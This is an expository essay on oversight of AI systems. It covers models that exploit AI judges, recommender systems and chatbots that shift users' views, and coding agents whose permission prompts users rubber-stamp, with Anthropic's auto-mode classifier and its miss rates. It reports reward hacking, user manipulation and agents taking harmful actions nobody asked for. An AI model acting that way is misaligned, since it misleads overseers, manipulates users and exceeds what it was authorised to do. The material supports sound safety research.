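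The judges' agreement rates did not predict this. Agreement with the stronger model was measured on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It was 89.7 for a judge that scored immediately with a list of criteria, and 85.9 for a smaller judge that reasoned first. Yet training against the first judge produced answers that the stronger model rated poorly, while training against the second produced answers that it rated highly but a person would find useless. Researchers usually measure agreement on answers that have not been optimised for the judge's score, so a high rate is a poor guide to how well the judge will assess optimised answers.

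The damage is easier to see in mathematics, because researchers can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school arithmetic problems with various model judges. With one judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. Training the same small model on the correct answers left its accuracy at 32 per cent. The judges therefore don't explain the lack of improvement, but the smaller judge probably caused the fall in accuracy.

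Even the larger judge accepted some simple mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A trained model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

Kenton and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a model from Google's Gemini family on harder mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval rose, but accuracy peaked early and then declined. They then added a critic, the same model trained to argue that a solution was wrong, and showed its criticism to the judge. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

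The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every argument, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also reduced how much it could usefully explain.

### Where a human verdict still enters

In Liu's experiments, one model produced the scores used to train the judges, the judges provided the reward, and that same first model assessed the result. Humans judged the answers only at the end, when the researchers read some of them and discovered the strategy.

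Commercial developers still use people at other stages too. In the training process OpenAI described in 2025, people write some of the example answers used at the start, users rate answers in ChatGPT, and expert testers try each new model before release. People also write the principles that the model judges apply. But these people mostly set the standard beforehand or assess the finished model, and hardly any of them decide whether a particular answer deserves a reward.

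Someone has to check that the model follows its written principles, however good they are. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations measured it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also advises developers to test the final system against human judgements not used in training. These checks would be even more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that without correct answers to compare against, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, because the judge's approval keeps rising afterwards. People could provide that comparison by giving blind verdicts on a random sample of recent answers.

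Such a sample could be small if the judge had gone badly wrong. In Wang's experiment, the judge ended up accepting 91 per cent of answers when only 25 per cent were correct, so at least seven in ten of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone who reworked 20 of them would expect to find about 14 mistakes. Reworking answers is easy for school arithmetic, but checking programs is harder. In Wen's study, students who had ten minutes per program accepted nearly half of the faulty ones. People checking such programs would need more time or better tools than ordinary raters get.

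## Recommender systems that change the tastes they predict

People who rate a language model's answers don't normally see the reward model's scores, so the scores can't sway them. Film sites, however, often show people a predicted rating. It comes from a *recommender system*, which is software that predicts how much someone will like a film, a song or a post. After a person has watched the film, the system may collect her rating and train on it. The rating is still her own judgement, but the prediction may have swayed it, which can create a feedback loop.

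### Ratings that follow a false prediction

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. Those who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings as before. Others saw a "prediction" that was their own earlier rating moved up or down by one point, and their new ratings tended to move the same way.

These people were remembering films, so the prediction may just have filled a gap in their memory. The false predictions were also all wrong by the same amount, so the experiment couldn't show whether a bigger error has a bigger effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues addressed both points with three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Their workshop paper *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* describes the experiments in detail.

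In the first, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them first read that a recommender system expected them to give it 1.5 or 4.5, numbers the researchers had made up. People who saw 4.5 before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, and people who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78. A group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

Showing the number after the episode, just before people rated it, made no clear difference (3.43 against 2.88). The number therefore seems to influence people when they choose a rating rather than while they watch, so hiding a prediction only until the show ends would not keep ratings blind.

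Other participants read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.25 instead of 0.70, too small to distinguish from zero. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable a system seems. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance. If the conclusion is right, a predictor that people trust more will also distort more of the verdicts it learns from.

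The second experiment used a real recommender system, trained on ratings from the first. Each of 197 people watched a show that the system expected them to rate between 2.5 and 3.5. Some saw the system's actual prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and some saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 above the actual prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. People who saw the actual prediction rated the show 0.13 above it on average, almost the same as those who saw no prediction.

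In the third, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the system could learn their tastes, then rated 40 more with a prediction beside each. The researchers left ten of the predictions unchanged and altered the other thirty by different amounts. The averages are in the group's presentation *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*.

| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating minus true prediction |
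|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | 0.07 |
| +1.0 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.53 |

The shift was roughly proportional to the false part of the prediction, at about 0.35 points for each false point. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the sitcom and 0.17 for the second experiment. The participants were paid volunteers in a single session, and the experiments measured what they reported, which may differ from how much they enjoyed the show.

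### What happens when the system trains on the result

A small model shows what this pull does to a system that keeps retraining. Suppose that

reported rating = (1 − a) × own view + a × prediction shown,

where a is the strength of the pull. Take a = 0.5, which is stronger than anything in the experiments but keeps the arithmetic simple. A person whose own view of a film is 2 sees a prediction of 4 and reports 3. The prediction was wrong by 2, but the site records an error of only 1. Its measured error has halved although it has learned nothing about her.

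Suppose the system uses her latest report as its prediction for the next film of the same kind. The table shows three versions of this loop, with each entry giving the system's prediction and then her report.

| Round | Honest display | Display one star too high | Honest display, own view also moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 2.5 | 4 → 3 (own view 2) |
| 2 | 3 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 2.75 | 3 → 2.7 (own view 2.4) |
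| 3 | 2.5 → 2.25 | 2.75 → 2.88 | 2.7 → 2.61 (own view 2.52) |
| 4 | 2.25 → 2.13 | 2.88 → 2.94 | 2.61 → 2.58 (own view 2.56) |
| Eventually | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2.57 → 2.57 (own view 2.57) |

If the site displays its predictions honestly, they converge on her real view. Each of her reports partly reflects that view, so the remaining error shrinks by a factor of *a* every round. In the meantime, the site looks more accurate than it is.

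In the second version, the system starts with a perfect prediction of 2, but the site adds a star before displaying it, perhaps to sell more tickets. Her reports gradually rise, and the system learns from them. The gap between its internal prediction and her report falls from 0.5 towards zero, while the gap between the prediction and her real view grows from zero to 1. In general, if the pull is a, a constant exaggeration of b leaves a permanent error of ab/(1 − a). With the pull of 0.35 from the joke experiment, one extra star leaves an error of about 0.54.

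In the last version, her own view moves a fifth of the way towards each prediction she sees. The prediction and her view meet at 2.57, so the system now predicts her view exactly, but it has also changed that view. A blind rating would confirm the prediction, because her unprompted opinion is now 2.57. To detect the change, the site would need a record of her earlier views or a comparison group of similar people who never saw its predictions.

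If the site exaggerates and her view also moves, her view keeps rising, soon by about 0.29 stars a round, until it reaches the top of the scale.

The averaging formula fits the data only roughly. If it held exactly with a = 0.35, showing people true predictions would have cut the standard deviation of the differences between their ratings and those predictions by about a third. It fell only from 1.07 to 0.97 for the jokes, and didn't fall at all for the television shows. There is good evidence that predictions pull average ratings toward them, but showing predictions may inflate measured accuracy less than the formula implies.

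A site that knew the value of a could undo the pull, since the person's own view equals (report − a × prediction)/(1 − a). For a report of 3 and a prediction of 4, this gives 2 if a is 0.5 but 2.46 if a is 0.35, so a site that misjudges a will also misjudge the person's view. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) address a harder version of the problem, in which the researcher has only the final table of everyone's ratings. Under certain assumptions, they can estimate which ratings reflect a recommendation and which reflect a person's own preference. If the preference itself has changed, no such method can recover the old one unless the data still contain some record of it.

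Recommendations also influence what people watch. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2020) simulated users who repeatedly received recommendations and whose choices then went back into the system. Popular items became more dominant, and the system's estimates of users' tastes shifted and became more alike. The effect was generally stronger for users in a minority group. Real people might resist more than simulated ones, or search elsewhere, but a system can't learn that someone loves silent films if it never offers her one.

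### Predictions that settle in the wrong place

Predictions of things other than ratings can also influence what they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such predictions.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. With a recommender system, the data depend on the model in use. D(θ) is the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is running, and that model's *performative risk* is its average error on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. The model with settings θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on D(θ),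 so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference. Suppose the coin decides whether a viewer likes a thriller. She likes 70 per cent of thrillers if the system predicts 50 per cent, and every 10 points added to the prediction raise the true figure by 2 points. If the system starts by predicting 70 per cent, she likes 74 per cent. After it is retrained to predict 74 per cent, she likes 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, both figures settle at 75 per cent, where the prediction is stable because it exactly matches the share she likes.

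The stable prediction isn't optimal, though. With squared error, the best-scoring prediction is 83 per cent. She then likes only about 77 per cent of thrillers, so the system overstates her taste, but its average error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Exaggerating reduces the error because it pushes her towards always liking thrillers, and people with extreme tastes are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the system's errors are small, and a viewer might well prefer the stable version.

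Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the model influences the data. This sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Two other numbers describe the measure of error: γ is a minimum for how sharply error rises as a model moves away from the best one, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, the models converge to a single stable point. In the film model with squared error, β equals γ and ε is the pull a, which is why the honest loop settled.

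If predictions influence behaviour too strongly or too abruptly, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers always believe it. When it predicts a jam, they stay away and the road is clear. After retraining on that result, it predicts a clear road and everyone drives there, causing a jam, so neither prediction can come true.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when influence is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst model available, even when the error measure is well behaved. This can happen once ε exceeds half the threshold for convergence, so retraining may converge to that model.

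In an invented example, a cinema puts on ten screenings of silent films a week. Regular screenings build a following, so takings per screening are 0.8 times the number of screenings. Total costs are half the square of that number. The manager assumes that takings per screening are fixed, in which case profit is highest when the number of screenings equals the takings per screening. She sees takings of 8 and cuts the programme to eight screenings, then sees 6.4 and cuts it again. Weekly profit falls from 30 to 19.2 to about 12.3, and eventually to zero, when the cinema shows no silent films. Her forecast of zero takings is then correct because there are no screenings to attend, so more data of the same kind would never give her a reason to change course.

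For an overseer, stability is therefore weak evidence that a system is working well. If its forecasts keep coming true without retraining, the system may have learned what was already true, or it may have created the conditions that make its forecasts true. The same doubt applies to sentencing software when the sentences it suggests become precedents in its data. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to try a different policy, at least on a random sample.

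The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. This assumption fails if people's views change permanently. In the last column of the film table, where the viewer ends up depends on the first prediction she sees. An opening prediction of 4 leaves her at 2.57, while an opening prediction of 1 would leave her at about 1.71.

### Systems that gain from changing people

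None of the loops described so far involved an attempt to alter anyone's taste. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, considers systems that would benefit from altering it. A recommender system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by understanding its users better, but it can also improve by changing its users, or changing which people use it, so that clicks become easier to predict. The "auto-induced distributional shift" in the title is this second route, a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes.

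Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when the system behaves as if it didn't exist. In the thriller example, a system that only refits itself to the latest data takes the viewer's taste as given and stops at 75 per cent. Exaggerating would still bring a gain, but this kind of training doesn't select for it. A system that tried many settings and kept whichever had the lowest error over the following months would reach 83 per cent.

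A change in training method can expose an incentive that had been harmless. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that this could happen when they added an outer layer of training that compared several copies of a learner and kept the more successful ones. Regularly moving the learners between groups of simulated users helped to hide the incentive again, because a learner that had changed one group no longer benefited from the change.

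Companies add a similar outer layer when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best figures after a month. That choice favours any version that makes people more predictable or more attached to the site. An engineer who inspected only the training code would miss this effect, because each version may have learned only to predict the next click.

Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed measuring the problem before a system is released. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they trained a model on records of user behaviour, used it to forecast how a new recommender system would change users' preferences, and penalised changes too far from a "safe" baseline. One possible baseline is how people's tastes would have developed without the system. In the experiments, systems that planned for long-term engagement learned to shift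 preferences, and the penalty largely prevented this while keeping users engaged.

Those users were simulated too, so the researchers knew their true preferences and could check the forecasts. A real company sees only clicks, and it may have no records of people whose tastes developed without a recommender system. It would also be using one prediction of people's tastes to check whether another prediction was changing those tastes.

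### Experiments with feeds and chatbots

Recent experiments show that feeds and chatbots change real people's opinions, although the effects of feeds look fairly modest. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days before the 2024 American election. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile political content people saw changed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

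*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023. Users whom the researchers moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, while those moved the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The theory of performative prediction leaves out lasting effects of this kind. Because of them, a company can't assume that withdrawing a system will undo the shift it caused.

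With chatbots, researchers can also vary how hard the system tries to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

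None of this proves that a commercial system has learned to change people because doing so makes them easier to predict. The feed experiments measured the effects of a ranking, whatever its purpose, and in the chatbot study the researchers asked the chatbot to persuade people. The evidence that systems learn to do this on their own comes mainly from simulations.

### Learning and manipulation

One objection is that all good advice changes preferences. A friend who recommends a difficult novel hopes to change what someone likes to read, and a doctor who explains a risk may change what a patient wants. If every influence on an overseer's verdict counted as contamination, then teaching the overseer anything relevant to the verdict would count too.

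One test for telling the cases apart is whether the effect depends on the truth of what the person was told. A patient who is told that a drug damages the liver should change her mind about it only if the claim is true. The sitcom ratings fail this test, because the numbers had nothing to do with the viewers but changed their ratings anyway. The viewers believed that the numbers came from a system that could predict their tastes, and it is reasonable to give some weight to a trusted source. But they had just watched the episode, so a forecast of their reaction could add little to what they already knew about it.

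A company could run this test by showing a small random group altered predictions, as the researchers did. If ratings follow false predictions as readily as true ones, the predictions are not informing anybody. Because deceiving customers is objectionable, it would be better to hide the predictions from a random group and compare its ratings with those of customers who saw them. The company could also tell people afterwards how a recommendation was chosen and ask whether they still hold the view they reported, which would help to distinguish a considered change of mind from a brief influence.

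Changes in taste are harder to evaluate than changes in belief, because there is often no fact for a taste to match. Suppose a site recommends opera for a year to someone who dislikes it, and by the end she loves it. The recommendations were bad by her original tastes, but by her new ones they did her a great service. If the site had recommended conspiracy videos instead, she might be just as grateful, and her gratitude would be just as much a result of what it showed her.

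In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other colleagues examined eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it ruled out changes people might welcome. Letting the person judge a change in advance, as Christiano's Hugh does when he rejects a plan to brainwash him, protects against the conspiracy videos, but applied strictly it would also have kept her from learning to like opera.

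She could consent to a kind of change without being able to judge the result, much as people do when they enrol on a music course. For that, the site would have to tell her beforehand which of her tastes it expects to change and give her a real chance to refuse.

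## Permission prompts in coding agents and rubber-stamping

A *coding agent* is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Before doing something that could cause damage, it can show the programmer the command and wait for her to approve or reject it. This is called a *permission prompt*, and she sometimes sees hundreds in a day. If she refuses, the command doesn't run. But users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve almost everything, and in 2026 Anthropic began giving the decision to a second model.

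### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Claude Code, in manual mode, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A user who wants one bug fixed may have to approve an edit, an installation and several test runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. The company blamed this on *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

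By August the approval rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since 97 per cent of the commands may have been fine. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they clearly examine some requests. But plans and commands are only loosely comparable. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while there is often only one sensible way to run a test.

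Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many users had therefore already stopped reviewing each command.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans, and on 22 October Anthropic said most Claude apps would follow the next week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan,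 with a few exceptions. Users can still switch back.

As Anthropic described the system in March, actions that only read files skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review later. Other actions go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before deciding. When an action is blocked, Claude is told why and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for permission. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

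### Predicting clicks and predicting considered verdicts

A company with millions of recorded approvals could train a model to predict the next one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar tool, an assistant that infers what data a user would let an agent access, so that the user has fewer decisions to make.

Predicting users' clicks would do almost nothing to stop dangerous commands. A program that always answered "approve" would predict the click correctly 97 per cent of the time but block nothing. Even a program that predicted every click correctly would block only the commands that the user would have blocked anyway. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August, people approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, so a program that gave the likelier answer for such commands would approve them all. In Friedl and colleagues' theorem,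 predictable human mistakes like these make training reward the wrong answer.

Clicks do contain some information. People in that experiment rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject about 3 per cent of all prompts. These are different groups of people, but the gap suggests that an unusually high predicted chance of rejection could serve as a warning. Somebody would still have to set the threshold by deciding how many interruptions are worth one avoided disaster, which can't be worked out from the clicks alone.

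Anthropic's classifier is a language model that follows written instructions. Its main task is instead to decide whether the user has authorised an action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

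This is close to estimating her considered verdict, the one she would give if she read the command carefully and remembered what she had asked for. But nobody collects such verdicts in ordinary use, so Anthropic has to define them. It supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion and disabling security logs, and users and their employers can adapt these rules. By August, the classifier was also designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier doesn't predict the user's verdict on these actions, and a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

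Even with written rules, the classifier still has to predict what the user would say. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, the user might have approved a similar action earlier without meaning to approve every later one.

### The planted command

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same ones.

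| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Under these conditions, Anthropic would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent by keeping the human prompt as a second check behind the classifier.

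The testers weren't working on their own code, though, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they're being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

Each tester also saw only one planted command. That is enough to estimate the average catch rate fairly precisely, but not to tell whether everyone catches about one in seven or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could have those people review the commands.

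Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester contributed only one observation, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. This would not be a problem if the software chose the moment of each observation at random from a session of fixed length, but Anthropic doesn't say how the software chose it.

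The experiment's biggest gap is that it planted no harmless commands for the classifier to judge, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, there was a harmful action, such as deleting rows from a working database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was serious enough to affect a live system. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4 per cent.

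Unlike the experiment, this comparison is realistic, but users chose their own mode. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible. If harm of this severity occurred only in work on live systems, and such work were 2.6 times as common in manual sessions, that difference alone would produce the whole gap between two equally safe methods. But engineers who switch modes to check by hand are presumably more careful than average, which would lower the rate of harm in manual sessions.

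The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety software flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they contain blocked attempts, that alone will lower the auto mode figure. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the planted commands, although both support the same conclusion.

### False alarms and outside tests

The August announcement gives no false-alarm rate, but the March one reported that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. The classifier also let through 17 per cent of a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that set is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

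The March rates show why accuracy is a poor measure here. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would miss 17 of the 100 dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones, making about 417 mistakes. A program that approved everything would make only 100. The classifier is still better if preventing one dangerous action is worth more than about five needless blocks. It probably is, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a needless block.

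*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found higher error rates on harder cases. The researchers tested an early version of auto mode in April with 128 requests, most of them vague about what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request and blocked 19.8 per cent of those that didn't. More than a third of all actions were of kinds that the classifier doesn't review. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their results show how much the miss rate depends on the work that people give the agent.

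In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several approval systems on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily do damage. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval step, a much smaller benefit than the experiment with testers might suggest. But Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used an agent other than Claude, so they didn't test the product as Anthropic ships it. They were also comparing it with a system of their own.

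Anthropic commissioned some outside tests. The safety company Apollo Research supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and never succeeded. But even without permission checks, only 0.09 per cent of hijacking attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. The independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result.

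### What a careful reader of commands would still miss

Wu and colleagues' own system addresses cases where people can't tell what a command will do from the command alone, however carefully they read it. For example, a standard command for clearing out a project's temporary files can delete those files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a separate file in the project.

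Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changed, and gives a summary to a model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, the system restores the earlier state. They tested the system on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that looked the same from the outside.

| Approval system | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions blocked |
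|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, on an OpenAI model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' approver, given the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, also given the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver could usually tell the two versions apart when it had the record of effects, but otherwise it could prevent harm only by being suspicious of almost everything. A programmer who studied the command for an hour without that record would be in the same position as the owner of Christiano's vault. The method works only for effects inside the copy, since nobody can recall a message the agent has already sent.

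### Letting users write the rules

If someone has to define the considered verdict, the user could do it herself in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

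One group of participants approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who decided every case blocked 59.6 per cent of the unnecessary actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked about 40 per cent (97 of 245). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Some people joined the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain, but most participants clearly didn't use the rules to decide anything in advance.

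With model review, participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the unnecessary actions. The model had passed all seven to them, so a person approved every one that went ahead. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan distinguishes what a task authorises from what a person wants, and someone who never asked for travel insurance may be glad of it. In that case, a rule about authorisation and a prediction of the person's preferences would lead to different decisions, so a developer has to choose which to use.

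Yan's study also shows that permission prompts don't always lead to rubber-stamping. People who decided every case approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions but only 40 per cent of the unnecessary ones, so their approvals depended on whether the action was necessary. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The prompts were in plain language, and there were only 18 of them.

### Reviewers who see a recommendation

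A permission prompt contains no argument for approval. Many professional reviewers also receive a recommendation, sometimes with reasons. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding reasons. In their experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries in a competition for ideas to improve health equity. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw both the recommendation and a written explanation from GPT-4.

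Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed AI recommendations more often when these came with explanations. Evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those working alone, but adding explanations did not improve the decisions further. People seem to have been responding to how persuasive and consistent the explanations were. The study also found signs that explanations may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

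Following the recommendation improved decisions on average. But human approval mostly repeated the recommendation, so an organisation would be wrong to count it as an independent second opinion.

Programmers may hope to avoid this by leaving individual commands to the classifier and making the larger choices themselves, such as whether to accept plans, which they often reject. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how independent such choices are. In the study, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

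A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its side. On the four choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. Had they ignored the agent, they would have matched the coin half the time. The result is what we would expect if the agent determined 72 per cent of the choices and the analysts decided the other 28 per cent themselves, matching the coin in half of those (72 + 14 = 86).

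More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. So requiring reviewers to give reasons for an approval would not show whether they had reached it independently. The effect resembles the anchoring of Shanghai prosecutors, but it arose from a conversation rather than a number on a screen.

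Anthropic ran this study too, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Even so, the random assignment makes a result this large hard to dismiss. The study doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad answer, because both options were reasonable and they lost nothing by following the agent.

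Better AI may weaken this kind of review further. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models reviewers who have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a person working with an excellent algorithm can do worse than one working with a mediocre one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that more reliable AI can also make it more expensive to motivate people to oversee it attentively. In the case of the planted commands, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a classifier stops 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, a person checking the rest would find one in about 9,000. A company that paid her a bonus for each catch would have to make the bonus nine times as large to keep her expected reward the same as without the classifier.

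### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and the courts but not ordinary coding agents. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on machines.

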